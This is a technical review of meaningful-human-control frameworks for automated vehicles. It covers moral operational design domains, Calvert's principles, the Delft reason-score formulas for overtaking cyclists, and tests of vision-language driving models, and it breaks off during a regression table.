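An ordinary operational design domain (ODD) describes where a car *can* drive, and may also cover how it interacts with its driver and with pedestrians. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to add where and how the car *ought* to drive, and they call the result the moral ODD. They compare this to a hammer, which can injure someone but shouldn't. Everybody knows this, so the user is responsible for using a hammer properly, but it is much less obvious what a car ought not to do.

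For the example car, the moral reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and making older people more independent. These reasons can conflict. Some of the people who would gain the most independence may be the least able to take over in an emergency, so the team has to decide whether the car is suitable for them.

The team also has to make the car stay within the limits. Geofencing can keep it out of certain areas. For example, the team may decide that the car shouldn't drive outside a school when the children are leaving, even if its sensors work well there. A geofence could close that street to the car for half an hour. Another technique, envelope protection, comes from aircraft, where it stops pilots from giving commands that would take the plane outside its safe limits.

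Other moral limits are harder to program. Engineers can try to guarantee that the probability of a bad outcome stays below some threshold, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that such guarantees would always hold in the real world. People also disagree about morality, so the boundaries will stay blurred. The researchers conclude that humans should decide when to depart from the moral ODD and may also decide not to use the system at all. In traffic, a driver has only seconds, so the designers will have to make many of these decisions in advance.

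A team has not defined a moral operational design domain (ODD) for its car if it can list the car's speed and weather limits but can't name anything the car is able to do and shouldn't.

### Compatible representations

The second property is that the human and the machine have compatible representations of the task, of who does what, and of each other's limits. Psychologists call a person's representation a mental model. In the vehicle example, the representations are incompatible because the driver believes the car is in control while the software treats the driver as in control. As a result, nobody is driving.

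Designers have to decide how much detail the software should represent. For a pedestrian, it might store only a position and a path, or also height, age and intentions. A child and an adult at the kerb can have the same position and path, and most people would want the car to be more careful around the child. But the software can also get any of these extra details wrong.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their behavior. It generally assumes that people plan rationally, which they often don't, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think it is probably not enough by itself. Even a perfect inference would reveal only what people want, and Veluwenkamp pointed out that this may differ from what they have good reason to do.

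People also need an accurate understanding of the machine. Training helps, and so does making the machine's behaviour easy to observe and predict. Before acting, a system can also test whether a person has noticed what it is about to do.

A simple check is to stop a trial drive at random moments and ask the driver who is responsible for watching the road. If drivers often give a different answer from the design team, the two groups' representations are incompatible. The example car might well fail this check, since its advertising emphasises autonomy but its instructions require constant supervision.

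### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take their third property from Flemisch and colleagues, who study how people and machines work together. It can be written as:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

One design rule is that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to do. Machines can have ability and authority, but only humans can have responsibility. No one can measure ability, authority and responsibility on a single scale.

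A driver may have final authority over a car and still be unable to control it, perhaps because they have lost track of the traffic or are out of practice. Removing the steering wheel reduces the driver's ability, and so does an alarm that sounds at the last second, because ability includes having enough time to respond. Automation can also change how people drive. Some drivers speed when the car helps them steer, which makes it harder to keep the car within its moral ODD.

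The example car falls short here because its driver is responsible throughout the trip, but the car can't detect whether the driver is still able to take over. The team could add driver monitoring and have the car either regain the driver's attention or move to a fallback state. It could also use shared control, in which the human and the machine act together. If none of this works well enough, under the rule, the team should consider making the driver responsible for less. The design clearly has a problem if the manual requires drivers to recover in a time that ordinary drivers can't meet in tests.

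Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reverse the rule in one place, writing that authority should not be smaller than ability. A team that took this literally could give a car that steers well the authority to steer regardless of what its driver wants. The reversal is probably a slip, because their examples all fit the original version.

### Links from the car's actions to people

Tracing requires a responsible person to exist, and the fourth property adds that other people must be able to find them. It requires links in both directions:

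- The forward link means that anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system knows, when making it, that they are responsible for it.
- The backward link means that investigators can start from something the system did and readily identify the human decisions behind it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original condition. They argue that tracing is lost when nobody can connect the outcome to their own decisions, even if everyone involved acted responsibly.

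The vehicle example is a car that, like John's, pulls over at a crash and reminds the driver of the duty to help. This supports the forward link. For the backward link, the team needs to log its own decisions, because sensor data can show that a car braked late but not who chose the braking threshold or what that person knew. The team can organise the log with a values hierarchy, which connects a broad value such as safety to something the car should be able to do, and then to a specific technical requirement.

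The backward link is missing if a company can replay every second before a crash but can't say who set the threshold or why. Even a complete log won't always explain the crash, because sensors, processors and motors affect one another in ways that no single decision determined. The log could also turn a junior engineer into the moral crumple zone. The rule about authority should prevent this, since an engineer who had no power to delay the release shouldn't take the blame for it.

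### From one car to the whole traffic system

The four properties can apply to roads and institutions as well as cars, but they don't give a team a map of the traffic system. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) provides one. It begins with other forms of transport. Crews who use automated systems to hold ships in position described the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". The preprint of the same title (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) also covers driverless metros such as Copenhagen's, which have an excellent safety record. Much of that safety comes from outside the train, because the tracks are separate from other traffic, staff watch from control rooms, and platform doors keep passengers off the line.

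The Integrated System Proximity framework extends the proximity scale from people to vehicles and infrastructure. Each of these three layers contains reasons, which range from distal to proximal, and "control components", which act on those reasons. The human components include policymakers, designers and drivers. The vehicle components include the driving software, and the infrastructure components include traffic control centres, signals and road markings.

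The chapter doesn't discuss automated lane changing, but the framework easily covers it. The following example shows how the framework might apply to a car that changes lanes on a motorway.

| Layer | Distal reasons | Proximal reasons | Control components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Don't endanger others; signal first | Pass this lorry now | Regulators, designers, driver |
| Vehicle | Change lanes only on motorways | Keep a minimum gap; don't swerve sharply | Driving software |
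| Infrastructure | Build lanes wide enough for safe passing | Keep traffic out of a closed lane | Control centre, signs, lane markings |

For tracing, the team checks which people shaped each component and whether they understand it. For tracking, it checks whether each component behaves as the human reasons require. Calvert and colleagues accept that people could argue about where some components belong on the scale, but say the exact position isn't critical.

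### Taking lane changing through the process

The framework doesn't show how anything changes, so Calvert and colleagues add a diagram that they call Operational Process Design. It consists of actors and feedback loops rather than numbered steps. The inputs are human reasons, which reach designers as public pressure, policy and law. The designers try to make the car's reasons match them, with a margin *b* in case the match is imperfect:

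reasons in the driving software → human reasons + *b*

This is shorthand for advice and can't be solved as an equation, because reasons aren't numbers. The margin could be extra time for the driver to take over, or a request for the driver to confirm an action.

The output is the car's behaviour around other road users, which people judge desirable or undesirable. Their judgement can lead to a deliberate change from outside, such as a software update, a new law or driver training. Calvert and colleagues call this "explicit distal updating". They use "implicit proximal updating" for what the driver, or software built to learn, can learn from experience.

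A team working on lane changing could follow the diagram in this order:

1. Collect the reasons. The driver wants to pass a lorry, a motorcyclist behind needs room, and the law requires a signal.
2. Turn them into limits. The designers restrict the feature to motorways with clear markings and set a minimum gap to traffic coming up from behind.
3. Add the margin, either by increasing the gap or by asking the driver to confirm each lane change.
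4. Name someone who understands each part, including how far away the sensors can detect a fast motorcycle.
5. Release the feature and look for undesirable results, such as near misses with motorcyclists.
6. Change whatever needs changing, which might be the gap, the law, the lane markings or the driver's training.

Judged by the four properties, the confirmation request in step 3 gives the driver more authority and probably more of the blame, but doesn't make the driver any better at spotting a motorcycle. A driver who presses the button without looking adds nothing to safety. Experience might make this worse, because someone who has confirmed 500 safe lane changes may have learned not to check the mirror. That would also be implicit updating, which Calvert and colleagues present mainly as a way for drivers to improve.

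The process also relies on people noticing that something has gone wrong. In one of the chapter's real cases, Tesla changed its software at the end of 2020 to let people play video games on the central screen while the car was moving. The games were officially for passengers, but nothing stopped the driver from playing while the automation was on. After media criticism, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation in late 2021 covering more than half a million cars, and Tesla locked the games in moving cars within about a week. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and web pages while moving, reported this to the same regulator, and recalled the cars.

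In the diagram, Tesla's feedback went through the public and the regulator, while Mercedes-Benz's went straight back to its designers. Calvert and colleagues think both updates improved control by removing a distraction. Neither update dealt with the underlying problem that drivers lose attention when they have too little to do.

### Calvert's nine principles

By 2025 there were several competing accounts of how to put meaningful human control into practice. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and tries to bring it together. The disagreements include:

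- who is in control. One framework for autonomous weapons, by Kwik, concentrates on the operator, while Ekelhof argues that control is spread across the whole military organisation.
- whether the concept is broad enough. Verdiesen and colleagues thought it dealt mainly with an operator and a weapon, so they proposed "comprehensive human oversight", which adds social and governance layers.
- whether humans should have control at all. Cummings argues that people make mistakes with automation and that machines do some tasks better, so authorities should certify machines for those tasks.
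- what happens after a decision. Supporters of "contestable AI" want the people affected to be able to challenge it.

Calvert also consulted six experts about which related concepts to include, and arrived at nine principles. Two of them are tracking and tracing. The other seven require a team to:

- distinguish between distal and proximal influences;
- consider the whole system, including how its parts interact;
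- evaluate existing systems as well as design new ones;
- keep updating both the technology and the people;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- specify how the human and the machine share control or pass it between them;
- build in redundancy, so that one failure isn't catastrophic.

Much of this was already in the 2024 chapter. The main addition is redundancy, which Calvert says the theory of meaningful human control didn't previously include. For lane changing, it could mean a second sensor that covers the same blind spot or, in some systems, a remote supervisor who can step in. The remote supervisor is a better example of redundancy in human control, because a second sensor makes the car safer and may help it track reasons but doesn't make anybody more responsible. Calvert also says that people should be able to contest how well a system tracks their reasons, which would give the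 motorcyclist a way to complain about the gap.

The principles deal with the dispute over operators and organisations quite well, because both have a place on the proximity scale. They are less convincing as an answer to Cummings. Calvert replies that whoever certifies a machine is a human with a distal role, so certification is part of tracing. That may be true, but a designer still can't tell from it whether drivers should be able to overrule a car that changes lanes better than they do.

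To apply the principles, a team first identifies the parts of the system. It then examines the people and machines close to the operation, those further away, the chain of control required for tracing, and the reasons required for tracking. The paper gives the least guidance on tracking. Calvert leaves the technical design of the AI outside the paper's scope, and the worked example is about medical diagnosis. The paper doesn't explain how much a motorcyclist's safety should count against a driver's hurry.

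### Whether two teams would reach the same verdict

None of these publications reports a trial in which separate teams assessed the same vehicle. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that a system completely missing one property isn't under meaningful human control, so two teams assessing their example car should both fail it if the manufacturer has written down no moral limits and kept no record of its decisions.

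The teams could easily disagree about the driver's ability. One might fail the car because it doesn't monitor the driver, while the other might give it a partial pass because the alarm is loud and the driver can take over at any time. Both could defend their verdict, because each property is a matter of degree and deciding how much is enough takes "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis". Even a car with all four properties may not be fully under meaningful human control.

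Coders in the interview study by Suryana and colleagues agreed poorly about strategic reasons, which adds to the doubt. Their disagreement matters less if the exact position on the scale isn't critical, but the teams would also have to agree on which reasons to include.

Two teams assessing the same design could agree on thresholds beforehand, such as the gap a lane change needs or the share of drivers who must regain control in time. Their verdicts would then probably match, but mostly because whoever chose the thresholds had already made the difficult judgement. Without thresholds, the requirements still help teams find what a design lacks and compare similar designs. For example, both teams would probably prefer a car with reliable driver monitoring to the same car without it.

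Regulators and manufacturers show little sign of having adopted these methods. In 2023 Calvert and colleagues wrote that neither group explicitly applied meaningful human control, although many of their actions were consistent with it. The researchers wanted governments to consider making it mandatory, with an enforceable action plan from each manufacturer. Two years later, Calvert still hoped to "break the impasse" over using the concept in practice. Calvert also argues that the principles fit closely with the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this similarity doesn't show that legislators used them.

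Tesla and Mercedes-Benz fixed their screens without using the framework, and Calvert and colleagues applied it to those cases only afterwards. It is unknown whether a team using it would have locked the games before the cars went on sale.

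## Putting human reasons into motion planning

Calvert's nine principles don't provide the numbers a car's software needs, such as how closely it may pass a cyclist, how long to wait, and how far to cross a line. Researchers at Delft have tried to derive these numbers from the reasons of the people involved.

Their work builds on a common way of controlling an automated car. A program called the planner adds up penalties for many possible paths and picks the path with the lowest total. A path that swings wide around a parked van gets a small penalty because it is longer, while one that passes very close to the van gets a large penalty because the gap is so small. Another program, the controller, then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to keep the car on the chosen path.

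Engineers set the penalties that a motion planner adds up for each possible path, so the total reflects judgements about safety, comfort and the law, but it doesn't show whose interests lost out. A penalty for sharp steering could be there for the passenger's comfort or for a cyclist's safety, and the planner adds it in the same way in both cases.

### A first formula for tracking

Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, present what they call a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control for traffic. They treat control as a ratio, so a car can be under more or less control. To calculate tracking, they list the people whose reasons matter, from the driver to society as a whole, place those reasons on the proximity scale, and then sum over the individual reasons.

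The setting is a city street with cyclists, human drivers, and automated cars that exchange information with one another and with the traffic lights. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the weather has no effect and that the engine and drivetrain work. They also limit the mathematics to the case of an automated car overtaking a cyclist, because they think a complete description isn't feasible. Describing society's values alone would take extensive research and still cover only a small part of them.

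They conclude that the case shows their approach is valid. A modelled overtake can show that the calculation works once somebody has chosen the people and the reasons, but not that the result matches what a real cyclist would think of the manoeuvre. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge the difficulty, quoting a warning from a review of AI ethics that important risks "may be unquantifiable, qualitative, or unobservable". They also point out that a society might want to give a driver rushing to the emergency room more freedom than one rushing to work. The two could be driving identical cars on the same road, so a formula that uses only distances and times would give the same result for both.

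### Scores for the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist

The later Delft formulas use only distances and times. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, return to the car stuck behind a cyclist and consider three stakeholders. Each of them gets a reason score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the car's behaviour satisfies that person's reason. The score stays at 1 until the car passes some limit and then decays exponentially:

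- The policymaker wants cars to keep to their lane. The score is 1 on the correct side of the centre line and e^(−0.2x) when the car is x metres across it.
- The driver wants to arrive soon. The score is 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist, and e^(−0.2t) after t more seconds. It is also 1 whenever the gap is larger than 12 metres.
- The cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable, so this score multiplies two parts. The safety part is 1 beyond 8 metres and e^(−0.2y) when the car is y metres closer than that. The comfort part is 1 until the car has spent 5 seconds inside the 8 metres, and e^(−0.2s) after s more seconds there. It is also 1 whenever the car is further away.

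For example, the policymaker's score is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, when the car is one metre into the oncoming lane. The driver's score is e^(−1), or about 0.37, after five seconds of waiting beyond the driver's limit.

The safety formula above corrects a sign error in the preprint, which subtracts the 8-metre limit from the distance in the exponent when it should subtract the distance from the limit. With the printed formula, a car 3 metres from the cyclist would score about 2.72 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the score would rise as the car came closer. Suryana repeats the error in one chapter of the 2026 dissertation but uses the correct sign in the next.

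Suryana and colleagues chose the variables based on studies of real road users. Drivers in a simulator became frustrated when something held them up under time pressure, and cyclists found it stressful to have a car close behind them for long. The exponential shape has weaker support. The researchers justify it by citing Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. But that finding is about how people judge uncertain prospects, which is quite different from how quickly a driver loses patience behind a bicycle. Suryana and colleagues do describe the formulas as representative models that others can adjust.

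### What makes the car change its plan

The scores belong to a supervision layer that sits on top of an ordinary planner and controller. The planner builds paths out of short, ready-made manoeuvres and searches them with A*, a standard algorithm that extends the most promising partial path first. It minimises

path cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × lack of smoothness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × use of forbidden areas

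where each w is a weight. Normally w₄ is so large that the oncoming lane is like a wall to the planner.

The controller uses model predictive control. At every time step, it predicts the car's movement a short way ahead with a simplified model, in which one front wheel and one rear wheel stand in for all four. It then looks for the accelerations and steering angles, within set limits, that minimise a sum of squared penalties for straying from the path, using large accelerations or steering angles, and changing them abruptly.

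The supervision layer also calculates each person's score at every time step. If any score falls below its threshold, which is 0.7 for all three people, the planner has to search again. During the new search, the software can temporarily lower w₄, which allows the vehicle to use the oncoming lane. With the corrected formulas, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Person | The score falls below 0.7 when |
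|---|---|
| Policymaker | the car is more than about 1.8 metres across the centre line |
| Driver | the car has spent about 11.8 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |
| Cyclist | the car is closer than about 6.2 metres, or has spent about 6.8 seconds just inside 8 metres |

If the car settles 10 metres behind the bicycle, the cyclist's score stays at 1 because the car is outside the 8-metre limit. The driver's score starts to fall after 10 seconds and crosses the threshold at 11.8 seconds, so the planner searches again and finds a path across the line. If the car follows at 7 metres, the cyclist's score crosses the threshold first, after about 5.8 seconds. With the formula's sign as printed, this would take about 7.8 seconds, because the error adds to the score when the car is too close.

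Suryana and colleagues simulated the situation with and without the supervision layer. Without it, the car stayed behind the bicycle, speeding up and slowing down, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed high, the driver's sank to almost zero, and the cyclist's fluctuated but gradually declined. With supervision, the car followed the bicycle for the first 11 seconds and replanned at 11.5 seconds because the driver's score had dropped below 0.7. It then crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, returned, and reached the goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dipped during the pass, and afterwards all the scores returned to 1.

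The reported trigger time doesn't quite fit the formula. At 11.5 seconds the driver's score could be no lower than 0.74, even if the car had been within 12 metres of the cyclist from the start. The discrepancy is only about 0.3 seconds and hardly affects the result, but this and the sign error are good reasons to check the formulas before reusing them.

The simulation shows that the parts work together. It is weaker evidence that the car has become more responsive to human reasons, because a simple timer that let the car use the oncoming lane after 11.5 seconds behind any bicycle would also have led to arrival after 18 seconds. The scores have an advantage over a timer because they leave a record of whose reason prompted the change.

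The record would also show that the driver's impatience was enough to make the car break a traffic rule. That is hard to reconcile with the group's own interviews, in which Suryana and colleagues found that experts consistently put safety first. The threshold rule responds to any score that drops too low, without ranking the scores by priority, and the response the researchers describe is to lower the penalty for breaking rules. This may help a driver who is in a hurry, but it makes no sense if the policymaker's score is the one that dropped.

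The policymaker's score would rarely trigger a new plan. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres across the centre line. Its score is 0.705, just above the threshold, so this score would not trigger a new plan however long the car stayed there.

### Ranking the ways past a cyclist

The supervision layer detects that something is wrong but doesn't choose between alternatives. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, add a way to rank them. They average each person's score over the whole path, multiply the average by a weight for that person, and add the results:

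score of a path = B × (w₁ × policymaker's average + w₂ × driver's average + w₃ × cyclist's average)

The weights add up to 1. B is a "balance function", which is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone.

The researchers based the test on a real incident in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a two-lane rural road 7 metres wide. The speed limit is 30 km/h and nothing is coming the other way. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

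With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Overtaking with a large gap ranked first when the cyclist had a high weight, and staying behind ranked first when the policymaker had a high weight.

Many people would find it alarming that the closest pass scored highest. Suryana and colleagues describe that path as having minimal clearance and limited concern for the cyclist, yet they take the result to mean that it satisfies the tracking condition better than staying behind. The formulas may explain the result. With an 8-metre limit, the cyclist's safety score is very low at any distance at which a car could pass on this road. It is 0.27 at 1.5 metres and 0.20 if the car touches the bicycle. Widening the gap from 1 metre to 2.5 metres raises the score only from 0.25 to 0.33. If this takes the car from 0.5 to 2 metres across the centre line, the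 policymaker's score falls from 0.90 to 0.67. The extra space therefore lowers the policymaker's score more than it raises the cyclist's, so equal weights favour the closer pass. The result seems to reflect a fault in the safety curve more than what people want.

Averaging over time makes the problem worse by hiding brief drops in the score. Suppose the cyclist's score drops from 1 to 0.2 for half a second during a 20-second path. The average falls by just 0.02, even though that half-second may be the only part the cyclist remembers. Suryana notes that designers could combine the moments differently, depending on their moral assumptions. For example, they could use the lowest score instead of the average.

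The balance function, B, doesn't offer much protection either, because it depends only on the weights. For a given set of weights, it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so it can't change which path ranks highest. B is the product of a term that shrinks as the weights move away from equality and the smallest ratio between anyone's actual weight and their ideal weight. With a weight of 0.6 for the driver and 0.2 for each of the others, the paper gives B as 0.487. The printed formula gives 0.40, and you get 0.487 only by leaving out a division, but this error doesn't affect the ranking. A designer could give the cyclist a weight of 0.01, and the car would still rank the paths while practically ignoring the cyclist. If the weight were exactly zero, B and every path's score would also be zero, leaving the car no basis for choosing.

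Suryana and colleagues suggest that a team wanting the car to obey the law strictly may have to change the balance function as well as the weights. Under their formula, however, changing the balance function would not affect the car's choice unless it made all the scores zero. A minimum acceptable score for each person, like the thresholds in the supervision layer, would protect the cyclist better, provided the scores were meaningful.

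The ranking is more useful for questioning a design. A regulator could look at the path a car chose and work out which weights would have led to it, without seeing the manufacturer's source code. If the only weights that fit put the driver far above the cyclist, the regulator could ask the manufacturer to justify that priority. The regulator would still need to know which other paths were available to the car, which is easiest in a system with a separate planner. *CARE-Drive* (2026) proposes a different kind of test for models that make decisions without one.

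### Distributing risk instead

Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp published a planner in 2023 that estimates the collision risk to each person and distributes it among road users according to ethical principles. Risk here combines how likely a collision is with how much harm it would do.

Ordinary driving constantly distributes risk. If a car moves left to give a cyclist more room, the cyclist is safer, but the people in the car are closer to oncoming traffic. Poszler (2024) points out in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* that even the distance a car keeps from others helps determine what counts as a fair distribution. Different principles can lead to different distributions. A car that minimises total risk might leave one cyclist in considerable danger if this makes several other people slightly safer, while a car that puts the most endangered person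 first would not.

The main difference from the Delft approach is that this one measures risk rather than people's satisfaction. Risk is at least partly measurable, since crash data can show how often a certain kind of pass ends in a collision and how bad the injuries are. It can also be compared between the cyclist and the passenger, because both can be hurt. But a planner that considered only risk would ignore a passenger's lost time and would not penalize crossing a double line when the other lane is empty. The Delft scores cover these reasons, but they measure satisfaction on a scale that the researchers made up.

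Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo have criticised planners like Geisslinger's for a lack of transparency about how the designers chose the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how the results fit with the law. Suryana and colleagues offer their framework partly as a response. It makes the conflicts easier to see, since each person has a separate score. The designers' choices are no better explained, because the weights in the ranking are equal only for simplicity. Poszler also presents a decision model for hazardous situations, along with a list of value-laden terms that still need a technical specification.

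A planner could combine the two approaches by first discarding any path that puts too much risk on somebody and then using reason scores to choose among the rest. The passenger's hurry could then influence the choice between two acceptably safe paths but never justify a dangerous one. This would fit the experts' priorities better than adding up all the scores.

### Who chooses the numbers

The researchers currently choose these values. Suryana and colleagues refer to studies of cyclists and drivers for their limits and thresholds. Such studies can help establish when a cyclist starts to feel uneasy, but they can't establish that 0.7 is an acceptable score, because nobody in them was using the scale. The constant of 0.2 also has a large effect. If it were 0.1, the policymaker's score would not drop below 0.7 until the car was 3.6 metres across the line, which is more than the width of the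 lane.

The researchers warn that a low threshold makes the car react late, while a high one makes it replan too often. They suggest learning the values from human data. This would make the car wait more like real drivers do, but it could also copy their bad habits. If most drivers in a city squeeze past bicycles, a car that learned its limits from them would do the same. Cyclists could help set the limits for their own score, and drivers shouldn't alone decide how much their time is worth compared with other people's safety.

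The scores may also not be comparable. The formulas use the same 0.2 for metres and seconds, so one metre across the centre line lowers the policymaker's score as much as one extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. Probably nobody decided that these were equally bad. This is a problem for the ranking because it adds the scores together, and the sum is meaningful only if 0.1 of the driver's satisfaction is worth the same as 0.1 of the cyclist's. The supervision layer is mostly unaffected, since it checks each score only against its own threshold.

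A related problem is that the relevant reasons sometimes don't settle what to do, perhaps because there is no common scale on which to compare them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that such cases are a challenge for tracing as well as tracking. In the cyclist example, the ranking will always produce a winner or a tie, because numbers can always be compared. But an option may win only because of the scale the engineer picked, and it would then be misleading to claim that the car had followed the reasons of the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist.

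Suryana comes close to the same objection in the dissertation, concluding from interviews with experts that human reasons depend on context and don't work like fixed values or isolated cost terms. Yet the formulas in the following chapters give every driver 10 seconds of patience, whether the trip is to a hospital or a supermarket. Engineers could adjust the limits for each situation, but the difficult part would be recognising which situation applies.

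### When no path satisfies everyone

The formal version of the supervision framework requires every score to stay at or above its threshold at all times. This rules out overtaking on the 7-metre road, because the cyclist's score is below 0.7 whenever the car is within 6.2 metres, and the road is too narrow for the car to leave that much room. The simulated car could overtake only because the software treats the thresholds as alarms rather than strict limits.

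This means the alarm could go off again while the car is next to the bicycle, when going back might be more dangerous than finishing the manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues recognise that the car's position and speed at the time of the alarm affect whether a new path is feasible, but they leave it to future work to decide how the planner should choose when reasons conflict.

By the formulas, everyone would be satisfied if the car dropped back to 13 metres and followed the bicycle for the rest of the trip. The car would be in its own lane and far enough away for the cyclist, and the driver's score would return to 1 because the gap was above 12 metres. But a driver travelling at 5 km/h on the way to an important meeting would probably not be satisfied. The driver's formula measures how long the car has been close behind the bicycle, when it ought to measure how late the driver will be. If the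 ranking had included this path as a fifth option, it might well have scored better than all the overtakes. It would also have been legal, so it may be the right choice even though the driver's formula measures the wrong thing.

These problems are fixable. A team could measure the driver's delay directly, use a steeper curve for the cyclist at short distances, and treat a solid line as a rule that the car either breaks or doesn't. Suryana and colleagues mention that police officers may see legality this way. But each fix would require another judgement and testing in many more situations than one car behind one cyclist on an empty road. The simulations don't cover dense traffic or negotiation with other drivers. The researchers also acknowledge that a threshold can't determine when it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic or how far a driver can see in hilly country.

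No one has asked the people the scores are supposed to represent, either. A researcher could show cyclists the four paths, or let them experience similar ones on a closed track, and compare their ratings with the formula. If they rated the large gap much higher, as seems likely, the formula would misrepresent their preferences even if the planner worked well.

The scores also depend on what the car's sensors detect. If a car failed to recognise a cyclist, as the Tesla failed to recognise the lorry in 2016, it would have no distance to put into the formula, so the cyclist's score would not fall before the collision. Suryana therefore argues that tracking has to involve every part of the system, including perception and prediction.

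## Testing whether learned driving models respond to reasons

The reason scores from Delft work best when a car has a separate planner with several paths to compare. Many newer driving systems instead use an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns camera images into a path or a steering command. Developers train it on recordings of driving, adjusting up to billions of internal numbers until its output resembles what the recorded drivers did. If those drivers gave cyclists plenty of room, the model may do the same. But no labelled number inside it represents the cyclist's safety, so an inspector has no reason score to read.

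### How images and text become a path

A vision-language model accepts pictures and text together and answers in text. It converts both into lists of numbers and builds its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. If you ask it whether to pass a cyclist, it might recommend overtaking and add a paragraph of reasons. A vision-language-action model also produces the path the car should drive. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four such models, which connect the written reasons to the path in different ways:

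- AutoVLA writes its reasons and then continues the same sequence with codes for small movements of the car.
- Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 write one sentence about what the car should do and why. A second component then generates the path, using both the sentence and the images.
- ORION answers several rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a "planning token", which a separate planner turns into a path.

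In all of these designs, information from the cameras can affect the car's path without passing through the written reasons. A car could brake for a pedestrian and display "slowing for the pedestrian" even if that sentence had no effect on the braking.

### Giving a model reasons to overtake

The Delft group's *CARE-Drive* (February 2026) tests models by changing their inputs and recording their outputs, so it needs no access to their internals. The researchers used three of OpenAI's vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano, and left out newer models because of cost and access. In the main tests, the models chose whether to overtake a cyclist or stay behind, but didn't do any steering.

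The picture, from the CARLA driving simulator, showed a driver's view of a cyclist. The text said that the cyclist was 10 metres ahead, riding at 13 km/h, and that the car had been following for 24 seconds. Overtaking meant crossing a double solid line. The reference answer was to overtake, because most experts who made a recommendation in the earlier interviews had favoured it.

The basic prompt described the model only as the decision-making component of an automated vehicle. The fuller prompt added all thirteen categories of reason from the interviews, with instructions to put avoiding physical harm first and weigh the rest against one another. Some prompts also included instructions to reason step by step ("chain of thought") or to assess the benefits and risks of each option separately ("tree of thought"). The researchers ran each version 30 times and counted the decisions to overtake.

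| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role and reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Role, reasons and chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Role, reasons and tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

The researchers report that structured reasoning without the thirteen reasons also produced no overtaking, but they give counts only for the plain role prompt. This suggests that the added reasons, and not just the structured reasoning, led to the overtaking.

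It is less clear how the reasons influenced the models. The fuller prompt presents legality as one consideration among others, so it may have worked mainly by giving the models permission to cross the line. A prompt whose reasons favoured staying behind would help to show whether the models responded to the reasons or to that permission. The researchers also supplied all thirteen reasons every time, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

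### A car coming the other way

GPT-4.1 went on to a second round with three scenes and two limits on the length of its explanation. With the tree-of-thought prompt, it chose to overtake in these shares of the runs:

| Scene | Explanation of any length | A few sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 77% | 97% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision | 93% | 0% |
| Vehicle behind, nothing oncoming | 40% | 3% |

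Oddly, when the model could write at length, it overtook more often with a car coming towards it than on an empty road. When it had to be brief, it never overtook in front of the oncoming car.

The researchers count the 93% as agreement with the experts and chose the tree-of-thought prompt for the main experiment partly because of it. But the experts had watched a video in which the opposite lane was empty, so their recommendation can't support overtaking into the path of an oncoming car, even if 8.5 seconds is a generous margin by the standards of human drivers. Because the researchers chose the prompt partly for this agreement, it is also no longer independent evidence that the model reasons as the experts do.

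### Which reasons changed the decision

The main experiment kept the picture with the oncoming car and varied the text. The time to collision took five values from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and the following time was 12, 18 or 24 seconds. The experiment also varied whether there was a vehicle behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, and whether the explanation was short or unlimited. Each of the 120 combinations was run 30 times, giving 3,600 answers.

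The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of overtaking (the probability of overtaking divided by the probability of staying behind):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

Here p is the probability of overtaking. T is the time to collision and F is the following time, both rescaled so that 0 is the shortest value and 1 the longest. B is 1 if there is a vehicle behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the explanation must be short. When T, F, B, U and L are all 0, p is 12.4%. Changing one factor at a time gives the following.

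| Change | Odds multiplied by | Probability of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time to collision | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Vehicle behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| Longest following time | 0.95 | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | 0.015 | 0.2% |

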